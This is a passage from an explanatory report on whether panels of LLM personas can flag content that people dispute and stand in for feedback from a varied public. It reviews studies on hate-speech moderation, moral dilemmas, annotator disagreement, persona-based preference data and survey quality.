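| 5–0 or 4–1 | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| 5–0 or 4–1 | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| 3–2 | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| 3–2 | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak expected people to disagree most when the personas gave similar reasons but different verdicts. People did, but their disagreement was only 0.08 lower when the personas' reasons differed as well as their verdicts.

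People disagreed much more about the 41 comments on which personas agreed for similar reasons than about those on which the personas agreed for different reasons. Yet Wawer and Chudziak describe the first group as candidates for automatic decisions. The sample is small, so the 0.59 is uncertain. Still, five personas that give the same reason may all be repeating one reading of a comment, even if other readings are reasonable.

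The threshold of 0.72 also depends on human judgments. Wawer and Chudziak tried values from 0.60 to 0.85 on 200 other comments and kept the value that best identified comments with high human disagreement. A team using the method on a new kind of output would need a similar sample of human judgments.

### How well it found disputed comments

Wawer and Chudziak counted the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement as highly disputed. They compared their method with several simpler signals, using three measures. The first is the correlation between the signal and human disagreement. The second is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen highly disputed comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other comment. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The third is F1, which falls when a signal misses highly disputed comments or flags others.

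| Signal | Correlation | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and reasons of five personas | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Difference between the personas' reasons | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Split in the personas' votes | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Variety of meaning in ten answers from one copy | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Agreement among ten answers from one copy | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| One copy's stated confidence | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
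| Classifier trained on 200 human-rated comments | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The researchers measured the split in votes by its entropy, which is zero for a unanimous vote and highest for an even split. Adding the reasons raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.72. Given 100 pairs, each with one highly disputed comment and one other, the votes alone would rank 66 correctly, and the votes and reasons together would rank 72 correctly.

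A correlation of 0.41 is modest, but systems built to predict human disagreement do not do much better. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports correlations of 0.34 to 0.39 for models trained to predict the variance of ratings of offensive language, and 0.44 for one trained on hate speech. The texts and rating scales differ, so the comparison is only rough.

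Noise in the human ratings also limits the correlation. Suppose two separate sets of annotators rated the same comments, and disagreement within one set correlated at R with disagreement within the other. Even if disagreement among personas tracked the underlying human disagreement perfectly, its correlation with either set could reach only √R. If R were 0.5, the maximum would be 0.71, and 0.41 would be 58% of it. Wawer and Chudziak do not report R, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the personas.

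The method depended on different prompts. When all five copies had the same prompt, F1 fell to 0.50, and combining votes with reasons worked no better than using the difference in reasons alone. F1 fell to 0.53 without the harm persona and to 0.54 without the free-expression persona. Adding a victim's perspective and a procedural one raised F1 only to 0.60. Most of the benefit therefore came from a few opposed perspectives.

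The result was similar with other models, with an F1 of 0.59 for GPT-5.4 Nano (a small OpenAI model), 0.57 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.58 for MiniMax M3. Wawer and Chudziak did not measure how much the scores vary between runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little. All the comments were in English and came from one public dataset released in 2022, which the models may have seen in training.

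Human disagreement tended to be higher when the personas' reasons differed more, with a correlation of 0.38. Yet it averaged 0.76 for the 168 comments above the similarity threshold of 0.72, and 0.64 for the 832 below it. Both results can be true only if the relationship changes direction somewhere along the similarity scale. Until someone explains this, a team should treat 0.72 as a setting that worked on one dataset, not as the point where a conflict of values begins.

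### What the scores mean for reviewers

The personas split 3–2 on 762 of the 1,000 comments, but only about 250 were highly disputed. A team that sent every split to a reviewer would therefore have a long list with many unnecessary cases. F1 shows how good that list could possibly be:

F1 = 2 × disputed comments flagged / (all comments flagged + all disputed comments)

Even if all 250 disputed comments were among the 762, F1 would be 500/1,012, or 0.49. The reported score of 0.50 for votes is slightly above this maximum, perhaps because ties put a few more than 250 comments in the top quarter.

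Votes also give a team little control over its workload. Five votes can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the shortest list that votes can produce has 762 comments. In practice, adding reasons helps mainly by letting the team shorten this list.

Wawer and Chudziak do not report how many comments their method flagged, and an F1 of 0.59 could come from a short list or a longer one. The table shows what three possible lengths would mean. The shortest list contains only the comments on which personas split for similar reasons.

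| Comments flagged | Disputed comments caught | Disputed comments missed | Flagged in vain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 | 111 | 139 | 16 |
| 250 | 148 | 102 | 102 |
| 400 | 192 | 58 | 208 |

If the team reviewed 250 comments, it would catch about 148 disputed ones, compared with about 63 if it chose the comments at random. It would miss another 102 disputed comments, or about two in five.

On an ordinary platform, a larger share of the reviews would probably be spent on comments that are not highly disputed. The study's comments came from a hate-speech dataset and had a high average human disagreement of 0.66. In the 250-comment case, the alarm catches 59% of disputed comments and wrongly flags 14% of the others. If only 50 of every 1,000 comments were as disputed as those in the study's top quarter, the same alarm would catch about 30 of them and flag about 130 others, so fewer than one in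 five reviews would concern a highly disputed comment.

### Choosing a threshold

How many comments to flag depends on what a review costs and how much harm a missed dispute does. Let C be the cost of one review, M the cost of missing a disputed output, and p the chance that an output with a given score is disputed. If a review always prevents the harm, the team should review the output when

p × M > C, or p > C/M

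For example, if a review costs $2 and missing a disputed output costs $20, the team should review any output with more than a 10% chance of being disputed. If reviewers correct only half of the disputed outputs they see, the threshold doubles to 20%, because each review prevents half as much harm.

The team has to estimate p from outputs that people have already rated, because the alarm's score is not itself a probability. If people disputed 30 of 100 outputs with similar scores, p is about 0.3. The team should also set M separately for different kinds of output, because mishandling a dispute about a mild insult may do little harm, while mishandling one about self-harm advice could lead to a death.

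The same costs determine whether the alarm is worth using. In the 250-comment case, using the alarm results in 250 reviews and 102 misses. Reviewing nothing would result in 250 misses, and reviewing every comment would take 1,000 reviews. The alarm costs less than reviewing nothing if 148M is more than 250C, so a miss must cost more than 1.7 times as much as a review. It costs less than reviewing everything if 102M is less than 750C, so a miss must cost less than 7.4 times as much as a review.

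A team could lower the threshold when misses would do more harm, but it would then need more reviews to find each additional disputed comment. It may be better to review every output that could do grave harm, as in the rules that send every high-risk comment to a person. A team that can do only 250 reviews does not need to choose a threshold and should review the 250 outputs with the highest scores.

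### Where people divide, models still tend to pick a side

Several studies find that models match people well on easy cases and badly on disputed ones. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from 1,618 dilemmas posted on Reddit. In one, a parent of two asks whether it is acceptable not to pay for a brother's graduate school. The researchers asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, then compared the shares of model and human verdicts that called the behavior acceptable.

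OpenAI's models were off by an average of 25 percentage points. Demographic personas, with ages and genders drawn to match the people who had commented, did slightly worse. A panel that mixed different models was off by 22 points. All the methods came close to people's verdicts when at least 90% agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the OpenAI models were off by about 34 points and the mixed panel by about 30.

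An error of 34 points on an evenly divided dilemma means a split of 84 to 16. An alarm could still detect that split, because the models must have been nearly unanimous on the dilemmas where they closely matched a human consensus. But 34 points is only an average. Russo and colleagues found that even the best models frequently gave the same verdict almost every time on highly disputed dilemmas, so an alarm would miss those.

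Russo and colleagues also found that the models drew on fewer values than people did. The models' ten most cited values, including autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most cited values. The researchers then gave the models sets of values drawn at random according to how often people cited each value on the same topic. This improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3%. Like the perspective personas, these prompts specify values rather than demographic groups, so the result supports building a panel from perspectives. But the value sets came from people's explanations of similar dilemmas, which a team may not have for a new kind of output.

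In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested models on ten sets of questions with no agreed answer, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. For sets with enough human answers, they mostly kept questions on which no more than 70% of people gave the same answer. The models could call a question debatable, declare a tie between two written arguments, or judge a debate between two other copies of the same model.

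The five models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but on every set of questions, all of them took sides more often when they compared two arguments. Debate usually made them less neutral too, and changing the debating models hardly affected the judge's tendency to take sides. In an early trial, GPT-4o often took a side even in its own answers unless the prompt offered a neutral option.

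This habit can be useful in a panel. Wawer and Chudziak's personas must choose whether to keep or remove a comment, so they can disagree only if their prompts push them toward different sides. Five copies with the same prompt are likely to pick the same side, which fits the poor result with identical prompts. A debate that ends in a single verdict would hide the disagreement that triggers the alarm.

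Asking one model whether an output is debatable might be simpler, but to work as an alarm, the model would also have to recognize the outputs on which people agree. Radharapu and colleagues didn't test this. They used only questions without a consensus, so a model that called everything debatable would have looked perfectly neutral.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, offer an explanation for the trouble with disputed cases. They used 20 datasets to test how well 45 models predicted the distribution of a group's answers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than spreading the answers evenly and 100 is a perfect match. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but worsened them on questions that divided people. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of the tuning, which makes models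 better at following the request but also makes them concentrate their predictions on too few answers.

### Asking one model how far people will disagree

A team could ask a model directly what share of people would object to an output, without using the panel. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this kind of estimate on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot replies. For 1,000 items of each kind, they calculated a variance from each estimated share and measured its correlation with the variance of the human ratings.

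| Judgment | Best result from prompting a language model | Best result from a small model trained on human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot preference | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The middle column shows the best of many combinations of model and prompt, so its figures are higher than a typical combination would reach. Still, a single estimate reached 0.46 on hate speech, while the five personas reached 0.41 on a different set of hate-speech comments. Wawer and Chudziak did not compare their panel with a single direct estimate. Until someone tests both on the same comments, a team can't assume that five personas are worth the extra cost.

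The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Asking for written percentages gave a better correlation than sampling ten answers in 95% of comparisons. The small trained models did best on four of the five judgments, but they needed thousands of items with several human ratings each.

Ni and colleagues also looked at 200 items of each kind on which between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority. On these items, models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, were off by an average of 22 to 26 percentage points when given no examples. Always answering 50% would have been off by at most 17 points. That answer couldn't flag disputed items, because it is the same for every item, but the comparison shows how far the models were from recognizing that people were closely divided.

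Reasoning-trained models beat ordinary instruction-tuned ones in only 18% of comparisons on the closely divided items. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found that the reasoning-trained models usually focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the ordinary models' reasoning dealt more with people's different backgrounds. Amin and colleagues found a similar problem when models reasoned about whether groups would find comments toxic. The models in both studies are now old, but developers still train models to reason on problems with checkable answers, so a team should test whether reasoning makes its personas better or worse at flagging disputed outputs.

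*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that models reasoned longer about the content-moderation choices that people found difficult, and suggests using reasoning length to select cases for human review. The study covered one task, in which models and people chose between pairs of posts. A choice can also be difficult without being disputed, since people may think hard and all reach the same answer.

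### Models can recognize a dispute without matching it

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give the best evidence that models disagree with each other more where people disagree. They had three doctoral students and 13 models use the same written rules to code 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text concerned taxes or contained negative campaigning.

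If a share p of the models answer yes, their disagreement is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven tasks on which the students agreed more, disagreement among the models averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the other seven tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. One dissenter among the 13 models gives 0.14 and two give 0.26, so a typical text that divided the students had about two dissenting models.

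Two dissenters out of 13 would be a poor imitation of students who divided two to one, but the rise is large enough to help with choosing texts for review. Nakamura and colleagues confirmed this with 165 crowd workers, who each coded 20 texts from one task. These were the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The crowd workers' disagreement was 0.14 higher on the second ten. Using only the two extremes makes model disagreement look more useful for flagging texts than it would across all texts, but the crowd workers' answers had played no part in choosing the texts.

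The models in this study had no personas and came from different developers. The closest result to a persona panel comes from small changes in the prompt's wording, since a persona is a larger change of the same kind. Most of the models were more likely to change their answer after a small change in wording when the students had disagreed about the text.

These findings are compatible with the failures that Russo and colleagues and Ni and colleagues describe, because a model can put too much weight on one side of every dispute and still be less certain about disputed texts than clear ones. The subject may also matter. Many of the political-science disputes were about how to apply a rule to an unclear text, while people who disagree about a family dilemma may understand it the same way but hold different values.

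### Evidence on chatbot replies

The results on hate speech may not carry over to chatbot replies. In Ni and colleagues' study, the correlation with human disagreement was half as high for preferences between chatbot replies as for hate speech. The models trained on human ratings found almost no pattern in the chatbot preferences, so much of that disagreement may be noise or personal taste. The annotators were judging which reply was more helpful, though, and people may disagree more predictably about whether a reply is safe.

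Studies of chatbot safety have tested related abilities. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the items in one dataset, and cites earlier work in which models disagreed less than people did on safety tasks. These results measure how often models disagree, but not whether they disagree on the items that divide people. Amin and colleagues tested estimates of groups' average ratings on the DICES safety conversations and found generally larger errors for less common racial groups. An alarm that relied on those estimates could therefore miss those groups' objections. Hu and colleagues' benchmark includes DICES, but its overall score combines DICES with 19 other datasets.

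DICES would suit a direct test of a persona panel. Researchers could have the personas judge all 350 conversations and check whether the panel disagrees most about the conversations that divided people most. Aroyo and colleagues kept more than 100 ratings of each conversation, so chance would usually shift the share of annotators calling it unsafe by no more than 5 percentage points, whereas with five annotators it could shift that share by about 22 points.

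### How much a panel repeats itself

Even AI reviewers built on different models make many of the same criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of 82 scientific papers from *Nature* and related journals in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Three models wrote a review of every paper: Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A group of 45 scientists then spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from these reviews and the journals' human reviews.

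Two criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for criticisms from different human reviewers. Some of the difference may come from the instructions. The AI reviewers all worked from the same prompt and could each raise at most five criticisms, while human reviews averaged about nine and came from people with different expertise.

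Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the parts of a paper addressed by 83% of the human criticisms, but they made the same point as only 46% of those criticisms. This is more encouraging for using AI reviewers to flag parts of a paper for a person to check than for using them to replace human reviewers. A person told that something is wrong with a figure can examine it, even if the AI reviewer has misidentified the problem. But an author who received only the AI reviews would miss about half of the human reviewers' points.

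About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms made points that no human had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those criticisms correct. So a flag on an output that people didn't dispute isn't always a false alarm, although Wawer and Chudziak's test would count it as one.

The overlap figure comes from three different models without personas, so it doesn't apply directly to a panel of five copies of one model. Copies share more of their knowledge, but prompts that assign them different concerns may spread their attention more widely. Kim and colleagues' results suggest using AI reviewers alongside human ones. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI hardly reduced the variety of criticism, but replacing all of them probably would.

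### Is human disagreement the right target?

People can disagree about a comment because they hold different values, because the comment or the rule is unclear, or because someone was careless. Wawer and Chudziak's method can't separate these causes, so an alarm based on persona disagreement could score well by flagging badly written comments, even if it missed conflicts of values.

Carelessness matters most when there are few annotators. Suppose everyone thinks a comment is harmless, but each annotator presses the wrong button 5% of the time. With five annotators, 23% of such comments would receive at least one dissenting rating. An alarm should not flag those comments, but a comparison with the recorded ratings might count each one as a miss.

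Unclear rules can cause much of the disagreement. In one task that Nakamura and colleagues studied, student coders decided whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was about 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers then wrote clearer definitions and explained how to handle mixed cases, and agreement on the same texts rose to 0.64. The clearer rules settled many disputes at once, whereas sending each disputed text to another person would have handled them one at a time. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement among models to find such weaknesses in the rules.

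When a dispute is about values, a reviewer adds only one more opinion. If the public divides 60 to 40 about a comment, a randomly chosen reviewer will side with the minority 40% of the time, and the majority of three such reviewers will do so 35% of the time. So besides a list of disputed comments, reviewers need someone with authority to decide which values the platform will put first, or how much weight to give a minority's objection.

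Some disputes shouldn't change what a system does. Radharapu and colleagues give the example of drinking alcohol, which is legal in some countries and illegal in others. A developer may want a model to follow local law instead of treating the question as open.

The opposite problem is more dangerous, because people can all approve of a harmful output. A chatbot might praise a user's reckless investment plan or give wrong medical advice in a confident, friendly tone. If most annotators like the reply, they will disagree little, and an alarm that lets the reply through will count as correct. In the DICES ratings, experts often saw a danger that most annotators did not. To catch these cases, a team has to compare the alarm with expert judgments or evidence of harm as well as with public disagreement.

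Escalation is useful only if reviewers then make better decisions, which is harder to show than a correlation with past ratings. Wawer and Chudziak did not include working moderators in their study. They propose a trial that would compare their method with escalation based on votes or on a model's confidence. It would measure the quality and consistency of moderators' decisions, their workload and the time each review takes. The trial could also test whether moderators should see the personas' reasons, which might alert them to a concern they had missed or lead them to adopt the first plausible argument they read.

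## Can personas stand in for feedback from a varied public?

Whether personas can replace people's feedback depends on what the feedback is for. Suppose a company is deciding how its chatbot should talk to grieving users. It could ask a panel of personas what is wrong with its draft policy, have them score 500 sample replies, train the chatbot on the replies they prefer, or present their answers to a regulator as public consultation. Evidence that supports one of these uses may be useless for another.

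| Use | What the personas must do | What happens if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objections | Raise some sound points that the team had missed | Someone wastes time reading bad objections |
| Scoring outputs | Match people's ratings, separately for each group that matters | The company chooses the wrong reply |
| Supplying training data | Prefer the replies that people prefer, without consistent errors | The trained model repeats the errors with every user |
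| Claiming to have consulted the public | No accuracy is enough, because people must have had a say | The company misleads the regulator |

### Finding objections

Personas need the least validation when a team uses them only to suggest objections, because a person reads each objection and decides whether it is sound. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that AI reviewers, even without personas, raised sound objections that human reviewers had missed.

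*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) describes software that lets personas discuss a task. The user chooses who takes part, who sees whose answers and how the personas should respond to each other, and another model can summarize the discussion. In one example, a chief executive has simulated employees criticize a memo about working from home, and gives more weight to the employees the memo would affect most. In another, a housing group uses simulated residents to find the best way to present a plan for a homeless shelter.

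In three randomized experiments, the software's simulated focus groups of liberals or conservatives helped write a text. Online human participants from the intended audience compared it with a text the model had written from a single prompt, and chose the focus group's version in 75% of trials.

Participants judged only the finished text, so the experiments don't show that the simulated residents share real residents' worries. The housing group might learn from its personas that residents fear losing a park and move the shelter, or it might use them to find wording that stops residents from asking about the park. Either approach could produce a more popular text.

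Ashkinaze and colleagues don't present their software as a substitute for human deliberation. They say deliberation inspired it, much as burrs inspired Velcro. People may accept a decision more readily after following the public reasoning that led to it, but Ashkinaze and colleagues don't claim that simulated discussions have this benefit.

The main risk of using personas this way is that a team treats their list of objections as complete. Interviewing a few people afterwards would show how much is missing. If those people raise 25 objections and 10 are not on the list, the personas missed 40% of them.

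### Scoring outputs

*A Persona-Based Evaluation Framework for Pluralistic Alignment in Generative AI* (Karagöz, 2026) proposes replacing a single AI judge with many simulated people. Karagöz wrote 40 personas by hand, aged 19 to 72, with a range of jobs, ethnic backgrounds and life stories. GPT-4o then played them and rated 250 texts and 250 images.

The personas gave the texts an average creativity score of 85.6%, compared with 85.0% from people in an earlier study by Karagöz. Karagöz treats this similarity as strong evidence that personas reproduce human judgment. But the personas' averages were between 84% and 87% on all five qualities they rated, from the relevance of the texts to the variety of the images. A judge that gave everything 85% would have matched the human creativity score exactly.

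The only other human rating was 90% for the images' creativity, which Karagöz compared with the personas' 86.6% rating for the images' sharpness and realism. The remaining comparisons were with automatic measures. None of these comparisons shows whether the personas disagreed about the same outputs that people did, or whether any persona's ratings resembled those of the group it described.

The personas also contradicted themselves. They had to give each output a number and choose a description to go with it. One gave a text 4.8 out of 5 for relevance but chose "Strayed from the main topic in multiple sections". Karagöz reports such cases as a sign that personas are unstable. A company using these ratings would have to decide whether to rely on the number or the description.

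A proper test would compare the personas' ratings of each output with those of the groups they represent. That requires naming the groups first, but 27 of the 63 persona studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed targeted only a "general population".

### Supplying training data

Training can tolerate random mistakes better than consistent ones. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and personas copy each person's preference but get a random 20% of them wrong. Then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the simulated preferences favor A, and with enough data the model still learns that people prefer A. But if the personas consistently favor B on a topic where people prefer A, more data only reinforces the wrong preference.

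Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, produced 317,200 simulated preferences in four steps:

1. They took basic facts from the census records of real Americans and added personality traits, values and habits. GPT-4 filled in further details and removed inconsistent profiles, which left 1,586 personas.
2. GPT-4 answered a question on a divisive subject without seeing any profile.
3. GPT-4 read one persona's profile and rewrote the answer to suit that persona.
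4. The researchers recorded that the persona preferred the rewritten answer.

The preference in the last step was assumed, and no one was asked. When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had also written both answers, so this shows that the model was consistent, not that people like the personas would have agreed. A model trained on these pairs might also learn to recognize GPT-4's rewriting, since the rewritten answer is always labeled as the preferred one.

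Castricato and colleagues asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas, four people to each, rather than to answer as members of the groups. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This agreement means that the participants and GPT-4 drew similar conclusions from the same descriptions. Wang and colleagues had treated this kind of imitation by outsiders as a sign of misportrayal.

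The dataset is still useful for testing new ways to train models for people with conflicting preferences. Researchers can't keep returning to the same thousand people to test each version of a method. Simulated preferences stay fixed, so other researchers can repeat the test. If a training method can't satisfy personas whose preferences follow from a written profile, it is unlikely to satisfy real people, but success with the personas doesn't show that it will.

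Newer work still judges personas by their plausibility. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes training data for assistants that offer help without being asked. The researchers simulated the daily lives of 1,000 personas based on census statistics, then checked whether the results were plausible for the population as a whole. A simulated population can pass this check even if most of the personas' preferences don't match those of the people they represent.

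### What a model learns from different groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used real people's feedback to measure how much it matters which group gives the feedback. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The replies came from a small model without safety filtering. When several people rated the same reply, their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

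Men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated replies about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model for ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds. If so, where 50% of women would rate toxicity above a given level, about 45% of men would. Where 50% of White participants would give a high rating for emotional awareness, about 59% of Black participants would.

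The researchers then trained seven small models separately on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini, which had matched human experts' judgments on 85% of test cases, scored the models' replies. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and models trained on White participants' feedback scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants' feedback. Training on women's feedback made replies 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's.

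These scores don't show that one group's feedback is better. Black and White participants may look for different things in an emotionally aware reply, and GPT-4o-mini's standard may be closer to one group's. A fairer test would have each group judge the model trained on its own feedback.

Technical choices mattered more than the choice of group. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less toxic the replies were with the first option than with the second. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several replies and rewards those that score above their average.

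| Comparison | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's feedback or men's | 3.5 |
| Five-point ratings or yes-or-no ratings | 4.4 |
| Every rating or the majority's rating | 8.4 |
| DPO or GRPO | 13.9 |
| Every rating or only unanimous ratings | 20.3 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority's rating did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety. But keeping every rating also gave the models more data, with 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 replies. Averaging each reply's ratings removed the disagreement and left one label per reply, yet the result was within 1.3 points of keeping every rating. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recording how toxic people found a reply, which a majority vote can lose.

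The study used no personas, but its results indicate what a developer risks by using bad ones. If a persona of a woman rated replies as men do, the model would end up about 3.5 points more toxic than one trained on real women's feedback. Personas that all give the same rating could do more harm, because a hundred of them provide no more information than one. The study covered only gender-related replies and small models, and other subjects may produce larger differences between groups.

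### What people lose when nobody asks them

One objection to replacing people with personas would remain even if the simulated ratings were perfect. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 13 papers and 3 commercial products that proposed or tested replacing human participants with AI. The reasons given included speed or scale (14 of the 16), cost (8), more diverse data (8), and protecting people from harm or unpleasant work (6). Ten supported substitution with few reservations, including the paper by Argyle and colleagues on silicon samples.

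Agnew and colleagues argue that substitution conflicts with three purposes of involving people:

- Representation means that participants' interests count in the result.
- Inclusion gives participants some power over what a developer builds.
- Understanding is what researchers learn by dealing with other people directly.

A prediction can serve only the first of these purposes, at best. Suppose a company correctly predicts that 62% of bereaved people would accept a chatbot that imitates a dead relative. Real participants might also have called the question offensive, asked what the company would do with the recordings, refused to help build the product, or changed their minds after hearing from someone who had tried it. A persona can produce similar responses, but it can't withhold consent on anyone's behalf, and nobody can hold the company to a promise made to a persona.

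This objection is weaker when people's answers would have given them no power. A rater who scores 200 replies for a few dollars rarely learns what the developer did with the scores, so a rater replaced by a persona loses some income but hardly any influence. The objection also doesn't apply to the housing group that uses personas to prepare for a meeting with residents, as long as it holds the meeting. Agnew and colleagues themselves do not rule out AI that supports participation.

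Governments face the objection most directly. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that US federal agencies increasingly use language models to analyze and simulate public opinion. The researchers warn that wrong estimates for particular groups could mislead officials about whom to contact and what to propose. Residents who learned that an agency had simulated their views could reasonably object even if the simulation was accurate.

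### The faults of human panels

Defenders of personas can reply that real survey panels are also flawed. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew Research Center report, studied 11,114 people who had signed up for online surveys. When asked about four things that almost certainly none of them had done, 18% said yes to at least one, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Nearly half failed at least one check by a commercial screening service, most often because of a poor written answer.

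False answers especially distort estimates for small groups. People claiming to be Hispanic were 22 percentage points more likely to fail the trap questions than those claiming to be White. Mercer attributes this to insincere respondents who falsely claim to be Hispanic or young, rather than to carelessness among real Hispanic or young respondents. Suppose a survey includes 20 real members of a small group, 80% of whom object to a reply, and 20 impostors who answer at random. The survey's estimate of the share who object will be about 65%.

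Screening can reduce dishonest survey answers but doesn't eliminate them. Before screening, 7% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, which hardly anyone answering honestly would do. Removing those who failed the trap questions cut the share to 1%. Keeping only people who could be matched to voter records raised it to 12%, partly because this removed many honest people who had declined to give their names.

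Panels that recruit a random sample offline largely avoid bogus respondents, so these respondents are as much a reason to use better panels as to use personas. Their false answers also affect personas, because a team that checks or corrects personas against a bad survey will move them toward those answers.

Human panels can also leave out much of the population they claim to cover. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Representativeness Index* measures this. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI and uses them to evaluate models. If p is a group's share of the survey and q its share of the population, then

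Index = 1 − ½ Σ|p − q|, summed over all groups

A survey with the right share of every group scores 1. If half the population lives in cities but 90% of respondents do, the score is 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6. Reweighting can restore the balance, but each rural answer then counts nine times as much as each urban one. CIP's formula for the loss of precision gives 0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1 = 2.8, so 1,000 reweighted answers are about as precise as 360 equally weighted ones.

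CIP's own Global Dialogues, which survey about 1,000 people at a time across more than 50 countries, score 0.99 for gender but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. The much larger World Values Survey scores 0.20. No survey of about 1,000 people could score 1 on groups this narrow, but Hadfield (2026) calculates that the Global Dialogues reach only about 43% of the highest score possible at their size.

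Simulated personas can't simply fill in for groups that surveys miss. Some of these groups also write little online, so a model may know little about them, and nobody can check the personas until someone surveys those groups.

Cost is a better reason to use personas, but it doesn't rule out asking people. Petrova and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models, and paid participants £9 an hour. If each session took 20 minutes, paying everyone would cost about £70,000, and a sample of 1,000 would cost £3,000 before fees. A large developer can afford either, but a small team that has to choose between two prompts by tomorrow probably doesn't have time to recruit people.

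Age divided the participants more than any other trait, and some models' ranks changed substantially between age groups. A company that asked only young people could therefore choose the wrong model. Despite the study's size, not every question was informative. Petrova and colleagues report that 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% of comparisons on the overall winner.

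A small team's realistic alternative to a persona panel is often the opinions of whoever is in the office. In that case, simulated personas may widen what the team considers, even if they are inaccurate. This is a reason to use personas to look for objections, but it doesn't justify calling the result public feedback. It also no longer applies once the team has the time and money to ask real people.

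### Giving a persona permission to speak

People could also authorize personas to represent them, which would meet part of Agnew and colleagues' objection. In *There will soon be millions of AI agents working on our behalf*, CIP imagines each citizen having an agent that knows their preferences, goals and values. If a state proposed to phase out gasoline cars, the agent would estimate the effect on its owner's finances and health, and tell legislators under what conditions the owner would accept the change.

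An agent of this kind differs from a demographic persona because its owner chose it and could presumably correct it or switch it off. CIP adds that it must know when to stop and ask. But it would also have to predict its owner's views accurately, which digital twins still do poorly, and the owner may not have formed a view on the decisions it has to make.

Some people might welcome such an agent. In its 2025 review, *Democracy and AI*, CIP reports that 58% of participants in one survey agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. But their agreement doesn't give any particular system permission to speak for them, or give anyone permission to simulate the other 42%.

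### Testing whether a simulated public is good enough

CIP has designed a test to find out when models can represent groups of people. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* uses the term "digital twin" for a model's picture of a group, not for a copy of one person. The test has three steps:

1. A model receives a description of a group, such as young women in American cities, and the group's real answers to earlier questions. It might learn that 70% of them find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable.
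2. It predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a question it has not seen, such as whether an emotional bond with a chatbot is acceptable.
3. The evaluators compare the prediction with the answers that members of the group gave in the Global Dialogues.

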